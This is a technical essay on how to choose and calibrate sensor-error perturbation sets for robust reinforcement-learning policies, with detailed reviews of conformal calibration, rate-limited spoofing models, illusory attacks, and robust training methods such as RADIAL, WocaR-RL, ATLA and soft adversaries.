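Suppose a car has two satellite receivers on its roof, each with an error of standard deviation σ, and reflections from the same buildings give the errors a correlation of 0.9. The Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 if both readings are 2σ too far left, and 8.9 if one is 2σ too far left and the other 2σ too far right. An ellipsoid with radius 3 contains the shared error and excludes the opposing one, while a box that contains the first always contains the second. Johnstone and Cox (2021), in *Conformal Uncertainty Sets for Robust Optimization*, use this distance to build ellipsoids with guaranteed coverage. But the covariance matrix has to be estimated from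 data. For 17 readings it has 153 separate entries, and a poor estimate can make the ellipsoid exclude real errors.

Correlation over time concentrates the readings that miss the band in fewer runs. If the error in each reading is a bias that stays constant for the whole run, each run has only 17 independent errors instead of 17,000, and a band of ±3.0σ contains every error in 95% of runs. The 99% band still misses an average of 170 readings per run, but all of them occur in the 16% of runs that have a bias outside the band, and the affected reading stays outside it for the whole run. Most real sensors lie between the two cases, so anyone who calculates a radius from σ alone has to guess how fast the errors vary.

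The right coverage depends on how often the policy can be allowed to fail. If the policy never fails inside the set, its failure rate from sensor error is at most the share of runs that leave the set. With 95% coverage, that share is one run in 20, which might be acceptable for a warehouse robot that stops when it detects a problem but not for a car. Under the Gaussian assumption, raising coverage from 95% to 99.9% of runs only widens the band from 4.7σ to 5.4σ. Real sensors have outliers that a Gaussian model treats as practically impossible, so the extra 0.7σ may add much less coverage than the calculation suggests.

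### Setting the radius from recorded runs

Conformal calibration, or conformal prediction, avoids the Gaussian assumption by taking the radius from recorded errors. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, survey its use in control. The engineer reduces each recorded run to a single score. For a scaled box, the score is the largest scaled error anywhere in the run:

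R = max over t and i of |eₜ,ᵢ| / σᵢ

With K recorded runs and an allowed failure rate δ, the engineer sorts the scores and takes the one at position

p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 runs and δ = 0.05, the radius is the 96th smallest score. A new run is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 101 scores, so the chance that its score is no larger than the 96th is 96/101, or just over 95%. The method works for any shape that has a score, including an ellipsoid, where the score is the largest Mahalanobis distance. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) applies it to a set of probability distributions.

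Lindemann and colleagues illustrated the method with a simulated robot that had to reach two places whose positions it knew only from sensors, with noise that had heavier tails than a Gaussian. They repeated the calibration 500 times for each of three sample sizes. The new sensor error fell within the radius in 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% of trials, against a target of 95%. They then subtracted the radius from the robot's allowed distance to each place, so a plan that met the stricter limit according to the sensor readings also met the original limit in reality.

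The 95% is an average over all the sets of runs that the engineer might have recorded. For one particular set of 100 runs, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. There is a 44% chance that it is below 95%, and a 2% chance that it is below 90%. Someone judging a requirement has only one set of runs and may want more assurance. If the radius is the largest score among 59 runs, it covers at least 95% of future runs with 95% confidence, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. (The simplest general correction that Lindemann and colleagues give would need over 600 runs for the same statement, since it rests on a looser inequality.)

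The number of runs also limits how rare a failure the method can address. A finite radius requires at least (1 − δ)/δ runs, which is 19 for δ = 0.05, 999 for δ = 0.001 and 999,999 for δ = 0.000001. Recording a million runs with a reference instrument for each new sensor is impractical, so for very low failure rates the engineer needs a physical argument for the limit, such as the sensor's range or a check that rejects larger errors.

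### When past runs do not represent future ones

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the scores, with the new score included, is equally likely. Scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but scores from successive steps in one run generally aren't, because a drifting error changes little from one step to the next. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) therefore treats each run as one data point.

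Earlier methods calibrated a separate limit for every step and divided δ among the steps. For 1,000 steps and δ = 0.05, each step's limit may fail only once in 20,000 runs, so the method would need 19,999 recorded runs. A single score for the whole run needs 19. Its disadvantage is that one limit has to fit every step, which is wasteful when errors grow. The heading error of the cheap gyroscope described earlier grew from hundredths of a degree after 10 seconds to about 16° after an hour, and a single limit would allow 16° from the first step. Cleaveland and colleagues give each step a weight:

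R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …, α_T R_T)

Here Rₜ is the error at step t. If C is the calibrated radius for R, the limit at step t is C/αₜ, so a small weight late in the run allows a larger error there. They choose the weights on one part of the data and calibrate C on another, because using the same runs for both would make C too small. In tests on predicting the paths of pedestrians and the altitude of a fighter jet, this method gave much smaller regions than dividing δ among the steps.

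*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) also splits its data, using half to learn the covariance of a prediction model's errors and half to set the radius. But the data came from the same expert runs used to train the model, so the errors may look too small. The paper argues that exchangeability holds because the robot meets similar transitions when it plans, but transitions can be similar without being exchangeable. The 200,000 transitions for one task also amount to far fewer independent examples, since many come from the same run. The chosen failure rate for a rope-handling task was 0.4, so even a valid guarantee would have covered only 60% of cases.

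Exchangeability can also fail because the policy changes. A policy trained against the new set may fly faster or look elsewhere, and its sensor errors will then differ from the recorded ones. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) accounts for this by adding to the radius a margin M, an upper bound on how much the new policy can change the score. If nobody can prove such a bound, the practical alternative is to fly the new policy, record its errors and calibrate again, as Swift's designers did.

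For other changes, such as moving from summer to winter, Lindemann and colleagues describe a version that enlarges the radius according to how far the distribution of scores might have shifted. If the assumed shift is large, the radius becomes infinite. The engineer also has to know the size of the shift, which usually requires data from the new conditions.

State-dependent limits still guarantee coverage only on average over the recorded states. Dividing each error by a predicted σ(s), as in the drone example, makes the set wider where errors tend to be large, but the limits could still be too wide in daylight and too narrow at dusk while containing 95% of runs overall. If coverage at dusk matters, the engineer needs enough dusk runs to calibrate those limits separately.

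A guarantee for single observations can also look stronger than it is. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal sets to restrict an aircraft's actions on a taxiway. For each camera image, the set of possible positions contains the true one with a chosen probability. If that probability is 99%, the set will miss the true position for about 10 of 1,000 images, much as in the 17-reading example.

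Conformal calibration does not apply to deliberate attacks. An attacker chooses the error after studying the system, so a new attack is not exchangeable with recorded noise or even with recorded attacks. The set for an attack should use the limits found in experiments, without a coverage percentage.

### Limits on offset, rate and duration

Suppose experiments show that a spoofer can move a car's reported position sideways by 20 m, but only by building up the offset over 60 s, because the receiver's software rejects anything faster. The offset can then change by at most 20/60 ≈ 0.33 m/s, or 0.033 m per step if the policy acts ten times a second.

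A ball with a radius of 20 m contains this attack. It also contains readings that jump from 20 m left to 20 m right in a tenth of a second, a change 1,200 times larger than the spoofer can make. A requirement based on the ball would reject a policy that fails only on such jumps.

Writing bₜ for the offset and nₜ for ordinary noise at step t, the engineer can describe the actual attack with four constraints:

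- The total error is bₜ + nₜ, with |nₜ| at most, say, 0.5 m.
- The offset is limited: |bₜ| ≤ 20 m.
- The rate is limited: |bₜ − bₜ₋₁| ≤ 0.033 m while the attack lasts.
- The duration is limited: bₜ = 0 except during one period of at most, say, 1,800 steps (three minutes).

Noise needs its own term because it can change completely from one step to the next. A rate limit on the total error would either exclude ordinary noise or be too loose to restrict the spoofer. The rate limit stops applying when the attack ends, since the reading may return to the true position immediately when the car drives out of range. That jump can be as dangerous as the drift, and a set that forces the offset to shrink slowly would exclude it.

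The duration limit should match how long the attacker can act. The roadside lidar attacker in the previous section acts while the car travels from 110 m to 40 m away, which takes 4.2 s at 60 km/h, or 42 scans at ten per second. For a bias that lasts the whole run, the engineer can drop the duration limit and set the allowed rate to zero.

With a rate limit, the adversary's choice depends on its previous choice, so the equation for the worst case needs the offset as part of the state. Leaving out the noise, it becomes

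Ṽ(s, b) = min over b′ of Σₐ π(a | s + b′) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ Ṽ(s′, b′) ]

where s + b′ is the true state with its position shifted by b′, and b′ has to satisfy |b′| ≤ 20 and |b′ − b| ≤ 0.033. The adversary may accept little harm now in order to reach a more damaging offset later. Everything else works as before if the policy acts on the current observation alone. For a policy with memory, the state also has to include that memory.

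Even with the rate limit, a policy that relies on the position reading follows the drift at 0.33 m/s and crosses the edge of a freeway lane in under three seconds. But the limit gives a better policy a chance to detect the attack, because a slow drift leaves the wheel-speed and camera readings intact, and the policy can compare them with the position.

For ordinary sensors, the engineer can calibrate the rate limit the same way as the size limit, by recording the largest change in the slow part of the error during each run. To keep the coverage guarantee for both limits together, the score should be the larger of the scaled size and the scaled change.

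### Temporally coupled perturbations

Research on robust training has used a simpler version of the rate limit. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, keep the usual ball of radius ε and also require that the disturbance change by no more than ε̄ between steps:

‖(sₜ − ŝₜ) − (sₜ₊₁ − ŝₜ₊₁)‖ ≤ ε̄

If ε̄ is at least 2ε, the extra constraint has no effect, since no two points in the ball are more than 2ε apart. Liang and colleagues mostly set ε̄ to ε/5, so a disturbance needs ten steps to move from one side of the ball to the other. They trained policies for five simulated robots against adversaries with this limit. Under temporally coupled attacks, these policies received on average 45% more reward than those trained with the best earlier method.

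WocaR-RL, one of the earlier methods, kept the robot fairly stable when the adversary could change the error freely, but the robot tended to fall to one side when the error had to change gradually. Liang and colleagues suggest that a steady push in one direction is harder to withstand than one that alternates. When they tried several values of ε̄ against this method, the attack was most damaging at about 0.02 and became weaker as they loosened the limit.

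That result is impossible for a true worst case, because the looser limit allows every attack that the tighter one does. The trained adversary must have failed to find the best attack under the looser limit. A good score against a trained adversary in the full ball is therefore weak evidence that the policy can withstand drift, even though the ball contains drift. A tester should attack the policy separately with constant and slowly changing errors, which takes little extra work.

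Like ε itself, the value ε/5 is not based on a sensor. With the joint-angle figures assumed earlier for Hopper, it lets the error change by 0.17° every 0.01 s, or 17° per second. The cheap gyroscope's wandering bias took an hour to produce a heading error of that size. The constraint is suitable when a designer knows that errors change gradually but has not yet measured how fast. Measured rates should replace it once they are available.

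*TCRL* lets the limit itself grow:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + α‖pₜ₋₁‖

Here pₜ₋₁ is the previous disturbance and α is a number between 0 and 1. The step limit never shrinks, and a persistent attacker soon raises it until it has no effect. Suppose the ball has a radius of 0.05, the step limit starts at 0.01, and α is 0.1. An adversary that keeps its disturbance at full size raises the limit by 0.005 per step, and after 18 steps the limit reaches 0.1, the ball's diameter, and no longer restricts anything. A growing limit could describe an attacker who gains control gradually, but it is a poor model of a drifting sensor, whose rate of change does not rise just because its error is large. The paper reports safety costs up to about 190 times lower than those of existing methods under these escalating attacks, but this result does not apply to drift in general.

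### Budgets for a whole run

Another way to restrict the adversary is to limit the total disturbance over a run. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the budget

√( ‖e₁‖² + ‖e₂‖² + … + ‖e_H‖² ) ≤ B

where H is the number of steps. The adversary can spend the budget however it likes. In the video game Pong, for example, it can save its disturbances for the moments when the ball approaches the paddle.

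An error of the same size ε at each of H steps uses a budget of B = ε√H (*Breaking the Barrier*, 2024). A constant position error of 1 m over 1,000 steps therefore needs B ≈ 32 m. A budget just large enough for this modest bias also allows a single isolated jump of 32 m, or an error of 3.2 m in each of 100 steps.

A budget is a reasonable model when each disturbance has a drawback for the attacker, such as using battery power or risking being seen. It doesn't fit a sensor with a constant bias, or a GPS spoofer, who needs no more power to maintain a 20 m offset than a 1 m offset. If the attacker can disturb only a limited number of frames, a cap on that number is easier to measure than B and usually more realistic.

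The main attraction of the budget is that it permits a proof. Kumar and colleagues add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σₛ to every observation before it reaches the policy. If the policy then succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, its success probability under any attack within the budget is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σₛ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For p = 0.99, the guarantee is 91% at B = σₛ, 63% at B = 2σₛ and 25% at B = 3σₛ. The proof holds even if the adversary adapts to everything it has seen so far in the run.

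The guaranteed scores were higher than the scores undefended policies achieved under attack in two of the four tasks, balancing a pole and playing one round of Pong (typically about 100 steps). Kumar and colleagues found that the guarantee did not scale to the length of a full game, and the conversion above explains why. Keeping B = σₛ against a constant error ε requires added noise of 10ε for 100 steps and 32ε for 1,000, and few policies can work with that much noise. The certificate will usually be too weak to support a requirement for long runs with persistent errors.

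The policies in these experiments used several recent frames, and the adversary could alter each frame only when it first arrived. The altered frame then stayed in the policy's memory for the following steps. An attacker on a sensor can't change old readings either, so a perturbation set for a policy with memory should have the same restriction.

### Attacks limited by detection

For an attacker inside the software, the risk of detection may be the only limit. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, replace the radius with a limit on how different the attacked runs look. If ρ(τ) is the probability of a sequence τ of observations and actions without an attack, and ρ_ν(τ) is its probability under the adversary ν, the limit is

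KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ν) = average over unattacked runs of log( ρ(τ) / ρ_ν(τ) ) ≤ η

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. In that case, a detector that uses only the observations and actions can't do better than guessing, no matter how many runs it collects. Franzmeyer and colleagues call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

In their example, a task starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3. An ordinary adversary always reports the wrong state, which cuts the policy's expected return from 1 to 0. But the policy now observes A twice as often as B, which a detector can notice over repeated runs. A perfect illusory adversary always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The policy then observes A in 1/3 of runs, the same as without an attack, and its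 expected return is 1/6, so the undetectable attack does only slightly less damage than the ordinary one.

In longer tasks, the perfect attack gives the policy a mirror image of the true starting state, then uses a simulator to work out what the policy would observe if it had started there, so every false observation follows correctly from the one before. Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained adversaries to approximate this, penalizing them when a false observation did not match what the simulator predicted from the previous one. They compared these with the trained adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021. Both kinds of adversary faced a detector tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of ordinary runs, and both had a size limit of 0.2 per step, after rescaling the observations by their largest value.

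| Task | Return without attack | Standard attack: return | Standard attack: detected | Illusory attack: return | Illusory attack: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,387 | 100% | −980 | 4% |
| CartPole | 500 | 9 | 100% | 11 | 4% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | −1,644 | 100% | −241 | 0% |
| Hopper | 958 | −762 | 96% | −261 | 2% |

The illusory attacks did less damage than the standard ones in every task but still made the policies useless, and the detector flagged them about as rarely as it flagged ordinary runs. The damage from the perfect attacks varied by robot: HalfCheetah's return fell to about 6, while Hopper's fell from 958 to 679.

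Ten people also watched short videos of the two simpler tasks. They marked 34% of the unattacked videos as suspicious, 32% of those with an illusory attack and over 80% of those with other attacks. Because there were so few participants and they wrongly flagged about a third of the unattacked videos, this is only rough evidence about human monitoring, and it is weaker than the result for the automatic detector.

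A detection limit is justified only if the attacker controls nearly the whole observation and can predict how the robot will respond, and if the system has a detector and a safe response that comes soon enough. The conditions on the attacker suit someone inside the software better than someone with a laser or a loudspeaker. In their comparison of attacks, Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the adversary no credit for any run that the detector flagged, as though the alarm always came before the harm. But a detectable false obstacle can make a car brake hard before any alarm is useful. The set for such a car should keep conspicuous attacks unless the detector has been shown to stop them in time.

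## Training a policy against the chosen set

After choosing a perturbation set, an engineer has to train a policy that performs well inside it. The most obvious method is to attack the policy during training so that it learns from the false observations, but this can badly reduce performance. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues used an existing gradient-based attack on half of the training steps. Even in tests without an attack, Walker2d's return was −11 instead of about 4,620, and Humanoid's was 234 instead of 5,271. Attacking every step lowered both returns further.

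More successful methods add a calculation to each update of the policy, usually a search through B(s) for the false observation that would do the most harm. This calculation differs between methods and limits which sets an engineer can use. For example, a search that treats each state separately can't enforce a limit on how fast an error changes.

### How much return an adversary can take

Zhang and colleagues' own method starts from a bound on how much an adversary can reduce the return. Under a fixed adversary, the policy is equivalent to a second policy that acts in state s as the original would in state ν(s). The lost return therefore depends on how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

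The total variation distance measures this as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If a policy steers left with probability 0.7 after one observation and 0.6 after another, and otherwise steers right, the distance is 0.1. Let D be the largest distance between π(· | s) and π(· | ŝ) over all states s and all ŝ in B(s), and let R be the size of the largest reward. The limit then follows in three steps:

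- After any action, the expected return lies between −R/(1 − γ) and R/(1 − γ).
- One false observation moves at most a share D of the probability from better actions to worse ones, which costs at most 2DR/(1 − γ).
- The adversary can do this at every step, and the discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ).

The result is

V(s) − Ṽ(s) ≤ 2DR / (1 − γ)²

where V is the ordinary value and Ṽ the value under the worst adversary. At a discount of 0.99, the loss is at most 20,000 × D × R. Zhang and colleagues published a slightly smaller constant, 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²], which gives about 19,800. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, call that constant incorrect and give the larger one. (The smaller constant is what the argument yields if the immediate loss of reward counts only once instead of at every step.)

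With either constant, the bound is useless for choosing a radius. Returns at this discount lie between −100R and 100R, so no adversary can reduce the return by more than 200R, and the bound improves on that only if D is below about 1%. Suppose the policy of the car in the first example commands a sideways speed of 1 m/s for each metre of offset, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. A position error of 2.5 mm then gives a D of about 1%. For any larger error, the bound allows a loss of the full 200R, although the car has 0.85 m to spare.

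A policy with a small D can also perform poorly, since a policy that ignores its sensors has a D of zero at every radius. In a three-state example by Zhang and colleagues, where the adversary can report any state, a policy that chooses its actions by coin flip has a value of 50 with or without the adversary. The best ordinary policy has a value of 100 without the adversary and 0 with it.

### From the bound to a penalty

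The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce. Total variation is awkward to compute, so Zhang and colleagues replace it with a larger quantity, √(KL/2), where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two action distributions. For these robots, PPO draws actions from a Gaussian with mean μ(s) and a covariance Σ that is the same in every state. The divergence then depends only on how far the mean moves, and the penalty, or regulariser, is

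κ × ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

The sum runs over the states the robot visited, which is easier to optimise than the single worst state in the bound. The weight κ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the ordinary training objective. Zhang and colleagues tried six values between 0.003 and 1.

The inner step searches for the false observation that changes the mean action most. An ordinary gradient search cannot start at the true state because the gradient there is zero. Zhang and colleagues either add noise to the search or use convex relaxation, which encloses the network's possible outputs between simpler functions and gives a proven upper limit on the change. For policies that choose from a list of actions, the penalty applies when a false observation could make another action look better than the preferred one. Convex relaxation can also certify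 that no disturbance within a set limit would change such a policy's action. With a limit of 1/255, it certified every action during the test runs in Pong and 47.5% of actions in the game RoadRunner.

Both versions work with boxes that set a separate limit for each sensor. The noisy search can also handle an ellipsoid, by moving each candidate back inside it, or a union of sets, by searching each set in turn. Neither version can handle limits on rate or duration, because the penalty is computed for one state at a time.

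Under the strongest of five attacks, the penalty raised the return from 914 to 2,468 on Walker2d and from 884 to 6,074 on Humanoid. Returns without an attack also rose. But on Walker2d, the penalty has protected poorly against newer attacks. When Andam and colleagues trained a policy with this penalty and attacked it at the same radius with 2,328 trained attackers, its return fell from 6,129 to 401.

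The penalty also does little about a constant bias. Suppose the car's position reading is always off by b, and the policy steers against the reading with strength k. The sideways speed is −k(x + b), where x is the true offset, so the car settles at x = −b whatever the value of k. The penalty lowers k, so the car takes longer to leave its lane but ends up in the same place.

### Penalising only harmful changes

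RADIAL, a method from 2021, accounts for whether a change of action does harm. It uses the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average in that state. Convex relaxation gives the lowest and highest probability that each action can have anywhere in B(s). The inner step computes the ordinary training loss using the lowest probability for actions with a positive advantage and the highest for actions with a negative one.

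Suppose a policy takes a good action (advantage +3) with probability 0.7 and a bad one (advantage −7) with probability 0.3, so the average advantage is zero. If false observations can shift both probabilities to 0.5, the average falls to −2, and RADIAL trains the policy to raise it. If the two actions were equally good, RADIAL would not penalize the shift, but Zhang and colleagues' penalty would be unchanged. With more than two actions, the extreme probabilities may come from different false observations, so RADIAL can guard against a combination that no single observation produces. RADIAL relies on convex relaxation, so it works much better with boxes than with lists of recorded faults.

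### Learning a worst-case value

RADIAL's advantages assume that the observations are correct again after the current step. A policy that expects the disturbance to continue may need a different plan. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2024), in *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary*, give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other wide but a longer way round. The narrow bridge is the better choice in clear weather and the wide one in fog. Making the policy less sensitive to each observation won't by itself make it choose the wide bridge.

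WocaR-RL, the method from 2022 whose training radius came up earlier, learns a second value function for this purpose:

Q_w(s, a) = r + γ min over ŝ′ in B(s′) of Q_w(s′, μ(ŝ′))

Q_w is the expected return if the policy takes action a now and the worst disturbance follows at every later step. The inner step uses convex relaxation to find the range of actions that false observations could cause in the next state, then uses a gradient search to pick the action in that range with the lowest value. Training then optimises the policy for a mixture of the ordinary and worst-case values. The calculation uses transitions that the robot has already recorded, so it needs no extra runs.

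Taking the minimum can push value estimates lower and lower, because a low estimate in one state lowers the estimates in the states before it. When Nakanishi and colleagues adapted WocaR-RL to a different training algorithm, the worst-case values on four robots dropped so far that performance suddenly collapsed as the radius grew during training.

### Training against a learned adversary

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proposed a more direct method called alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA). The adversary is the same kind of network they used to attack the Ant robot. It outputs a disturbance, and the program moves the disturbance back inside B(s) if it falls outside. Training alternates between improving the adversary with the policy held fixed and improving the policy with the adversary held fixed.

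The adversary treats the policy and the robot together as its environment, so it needs no gradients or bounds from the policy. ATLA is the most flexible of these methods because it works with any set, as long as the program can turn the output of the adversary's network into a member of that set. This includes sets with missing readings or a removed sector of a lidar scan. It also works with a rate limit if the adversary receives its previous disturbance as an input. For the spoofer in the previous section, the network would output a change in the offset, and the program would limit that change to 0.033 m per step.

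Training the adversary takes extra simulated experience, so ATLA typically uses twice as many steps as ordinary PPO. Another drawback is that the policy learns to withstand only the attacks that the adversary finds.

### Adjusting the penalty automatically

In 2026, Andam and colleagues combined these methods and automated the choice of the penalty's weight. They proved bounds on the lost return that contain the RADIAL or WocaR-RL objective plus Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which offers a reason for the common finding that adding the penalty helps the other two methods. On Walker2d, the worst return across all attackers rose from 185 to 4,444 for WocaR-RL and from 543 to 3,977 for RADIAL.

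They then turned the penalty into a constraint. The engineer states a tolerance η, such as 20%, and training maximises the ordinary return subject to

J(π) − J(π under attack) ≤ η |J(π)|

where J is the expected return. The program replaces the left-hand side with one of the proven limits. The penalty's weight rises while the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and falls once it doesn't. Policies trained this way had the best worst-case return on all three robots: 4,802 on HalfCheetah, 1,487 on Hopper and 4,644 on Walker2d. The test took about 33,000 processor-hours. These figures are probably somewhat flattering for every method, because Andam and colleagues trained many policies and reported the one that did best under attack.

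The tolerance is not a guarantee, although it is attractive to someone writing a requirement. The Hopper policy had a tolerance of 20% and lost 43% of its return under the worst attack, while the HalfCheetah policy had a tolerance of 50% and lost 4%. An exact match was unlikely because the constraint applies to discounted returns and these percentages to undiscounted totals. The program also drops some terms from the proven limit and rescales others to keep training stable, so the guarantee no longer holds. A tighter tolerance can also be less safe. With one of the methods, cutting it from 20% to 10% reduced HalfCheetah's return under attack from about 4,680 to 890.

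Automatic weighting still leaves the set to the engineer. Andam and colleagues used the standard radii.

### Tying the adversary to a noise distribution

All the methods so far treat every false observation in B(s) as equally available to the adversary, however rare it is in practice. Nakanishi and colleagues drop the hard boundary and start from a known distribution of sensor noise, p(ŝ | s). Their adversary draws false observations from its own distribution ν and pays a penalty for departing from p. In each state, it minimises

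average over ŝ from ν of Q(s, ŝ) + α KL(ν ‖ p)

where Q(s, ŝ) is the expected return when the true state is s and the policy acts on ŝ. Setting the derivative for each observation's probability to zero, while keeping the total at 1, gives Q + α(log ν − log p) = constant, and therefore

ν(ŝ | s) ∝ p(ŝ | s) exp(−Q(s, ŝ)/α)

The adversary starts from the real noise distribution p and makes each false observation more likely the more damage it does. If α is very large, the adversary reproduces the noise. As α approaches zero, the adversary always picks the worst observation possible under p. The usual worst-case adversary is therefore a special case, with p uniform over a ball and α close to zero.

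The car beside the wall shows the effect of α. The correct reading had a value of 10, the "too far right" reading 9.1, and the dangerous "too far left" reading 4.6. The table gives the probability of the dangerous reading for two kinds of sensor.

| α | All three readings equally likely | Correct reading 98%, each false one 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 33% | 1% |
| 10 | 45% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 63% | 3.7% |
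| 1 | 98% | 69% |
| Near zero | 100% | 100% |

The program draws 64 false observations from p, computes the policy's action for each, and selects one with probability proportional to exp(−Q/α). This method needs no gradients and no formula for p, so the draws could come from a fitted error model or directly from a log. The program applies the attacks only when computing updates, while the simulated robot runs undisturbed. This suits algorithms that learn from stored experience, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), which Nakanishi and colleagues used.

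They trained policies for four robots with Gaussian noise and α = 4, and compared them with SAC policies trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, tuned to do about equally well without an attack. These are the median returns over 16 training runs under a soft attack that also used α = 4:

| Robot | Conventional | With penalty | With soft adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 423 | 3,321 | 6,026 |
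| Hopper | 414 | 2,626 | 3,160 |
| Walker2d | 1,848 | 4,753 | 5,005 |
| Ant | 162 | 2,637 | 3,940 |

The test favours the policies trained with the soft adversary, because they had trained against the same attack. With α near zero, the penalty did better on Hopper (1,416 against 568) and Walker2d. Robust training also reduced the return without an attack on HalfCheetah, from 13,111 to 7,721.

The noise in these experiments had a standard deviation of 0.30 normalised units for Hopper and 0.15 for the others, and it was not measured either. The method can use real sensor data, but these results do not show how well it works with such data.

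### Choosing α

The soft adversary replaces ε, a size of error, with α, an amount of return, and both are hard to choose. If one false observation lowers return by α more than another, the adversary gives it extra weight by a factor of about 2.7. Multiplying all rewards by ten therefore makes the adversary much stronger unless α also rises tenfold. An α of 4 can mean different things on different robots, just as a radius of 0.075 standard deviations can on different sensors.

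The number of draws also limits the adversary. A Gaussian is unbounded, so an adversary with α near zero and unlimited draws could report anything. With 64 draws, it reports the worst of the 64 at every step, while chance alone would produce a draw that bad about once in 64 steps.

One reasonable way to set α is to use the runs held out when fitting the noise model. If the dangerous reading makes up 1% of the fitted data but 3% of readings on the held-out days, an α of 5 in the car example raises its probability to about the same level (2.9%), while an α of 1 makes the adversary far too strong. With many sensors, an engineer can compare how often errors exceed a given size under the adversary and in the held-out runs. Nakanishi and colleagues instead tuned α until the policies were robust without losing much return in ordinary conditions, which gives little evidence of whether the adversary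 resembles a real sensor.

### The 2025 follow-up

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) used the soft adversary in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the adversary's values are the policy's own values under attack with the sign reversed, so the adversary doesn't need the extra training runs that ATLA requires. Their methods took between 0.5 and 3 million steps per robot, compared with 10 to 20 million for ATLA. They returned to a uniform p over the standard balls, so the paper does not advance the use of measured noise beyond what had been done by 2024.

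The table shows the lowest return across eight attacks for the median policy of each method.

| Method (base algorithm) | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (SAC) | −51 | 2,979 | 337 | −1,953 |
| Penalty (PPO) | 2,839 | 1,528 | 281 | 3,196 |
| Penalty (SAC) | 2,026 | 2,947 | 5,180 | 68 |
| ATLA (PPO) | 3,504 | 1,806 | 2,359 | 2,408 |
| WocaR-RL (PPO) | 1,566 | 1,575 | 3,791 | −637 |
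| Soft adversary (SAC) | 3,584 | 2,986 | 4,981 | 2,757 |
| Mixture of uniform noise and worst case (SAC) | 4,647 | 3,212 | 3,442 | 1,487 |

The two new methods in the last rows rank first on HalfCheetah and Hopper and are the most consistent overall, but the penalty ranks first on the other two robots. The base algorithm can matter more than the robust method. On Hopper, a conventional SAC policy withstood the attacks better than any of the robust PPO policies. An engineer should therefore try two or three methods on the actual machine before choosing one.

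On Ant, a simulated robot, training with the soft adversary failed when the adversary disturbed every observation, which Nakanishi and colleagues attribute to excessive pessimism. Disturbing about half of the observations generally worked. Excessive pessimism may also explain why the simple adversarial training of 2020 failed, although that method failed even when only half of the observations were disturbed.

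### Training on sampled noise

The simplest alternative is to add randomly drawn sensor errors to the observations during training and maximise the average return. This requires no adversary or inner step, and it works with any errors an engineer can record or simulate. A whole recorded run captures bias, delays, gaps and correlations more faithfully than any of the sets above. The racing drone Swift, described earlier, is the best example of this approach.

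Rare errors, even dangerous ones, hardly affect an average. With the 98% sensor, the centred car has an average value of 9.94, compared with 10 for a perfect sensor, so training on the average puts little weight on the dangerous reading. To correct this, the engineer can raise the penalty for hitting the wall or include the rare fault in training more often than it really occurs. The soft adversary in effect makes the most harmful errors more frequent automatically.

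Nakanishi and colleagues tested the difference in 2024 by reducing the number of draws from 64 to one, which turns their method into training on sampled noise. On HalfCheetah, the resulting policies earned more reward without an attack but less under strong attacks. Training on sampled noise may therefore be the better choice for a machine that nobody is likely to attack.

### Policies that remember

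A policy that acts only on the current observation cannot tell a false reading from a true one. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that this weakness remains even without a neural network. In a small grid world with a target and several traps, they let an adversary report any neighbouring cell instead of the true one. The best ordinary policy repeatedly ran into a trap. It was stored as a table, so making a network smoother would not have helped.

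The best policy against a fixed adversary is the solution to a POMDP, so it generally depends on past observations and actions. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave their policies a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and found them more robust than policies without memory.

Memory helps most with errors that last. Averaging 100 readings with independent noise cuts the error by a factor of ten but leaves a bias unchanged. The policy needs a second source of information to detect a bias. Wheel-speed data can reveal a drifting position reading, as in the spoofing example, but not a constant bias present from the start, since both sensors then show the same motion. A camera that detects the lane markings can reveal both kinds of bias.

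### Which method for which disturbance

| Disturbance | Method | How to set it up |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary noise | Sampled noise | Draw whole error sequences from logs or a fitted model |
| Noise with rare, dangerous errors | Soft adversary | Use the measured noise as p, and set α from held-out runs |
| Bias and drift | Sampled bias and a policy with memory | Draw one offset per run, let it drift at the measured rate, and include a sensor that can reveal it |
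| Small attacks on many readings | Penalty, alone or with RADIAL or WocaR-RL | Use a separate limit for each sensor |
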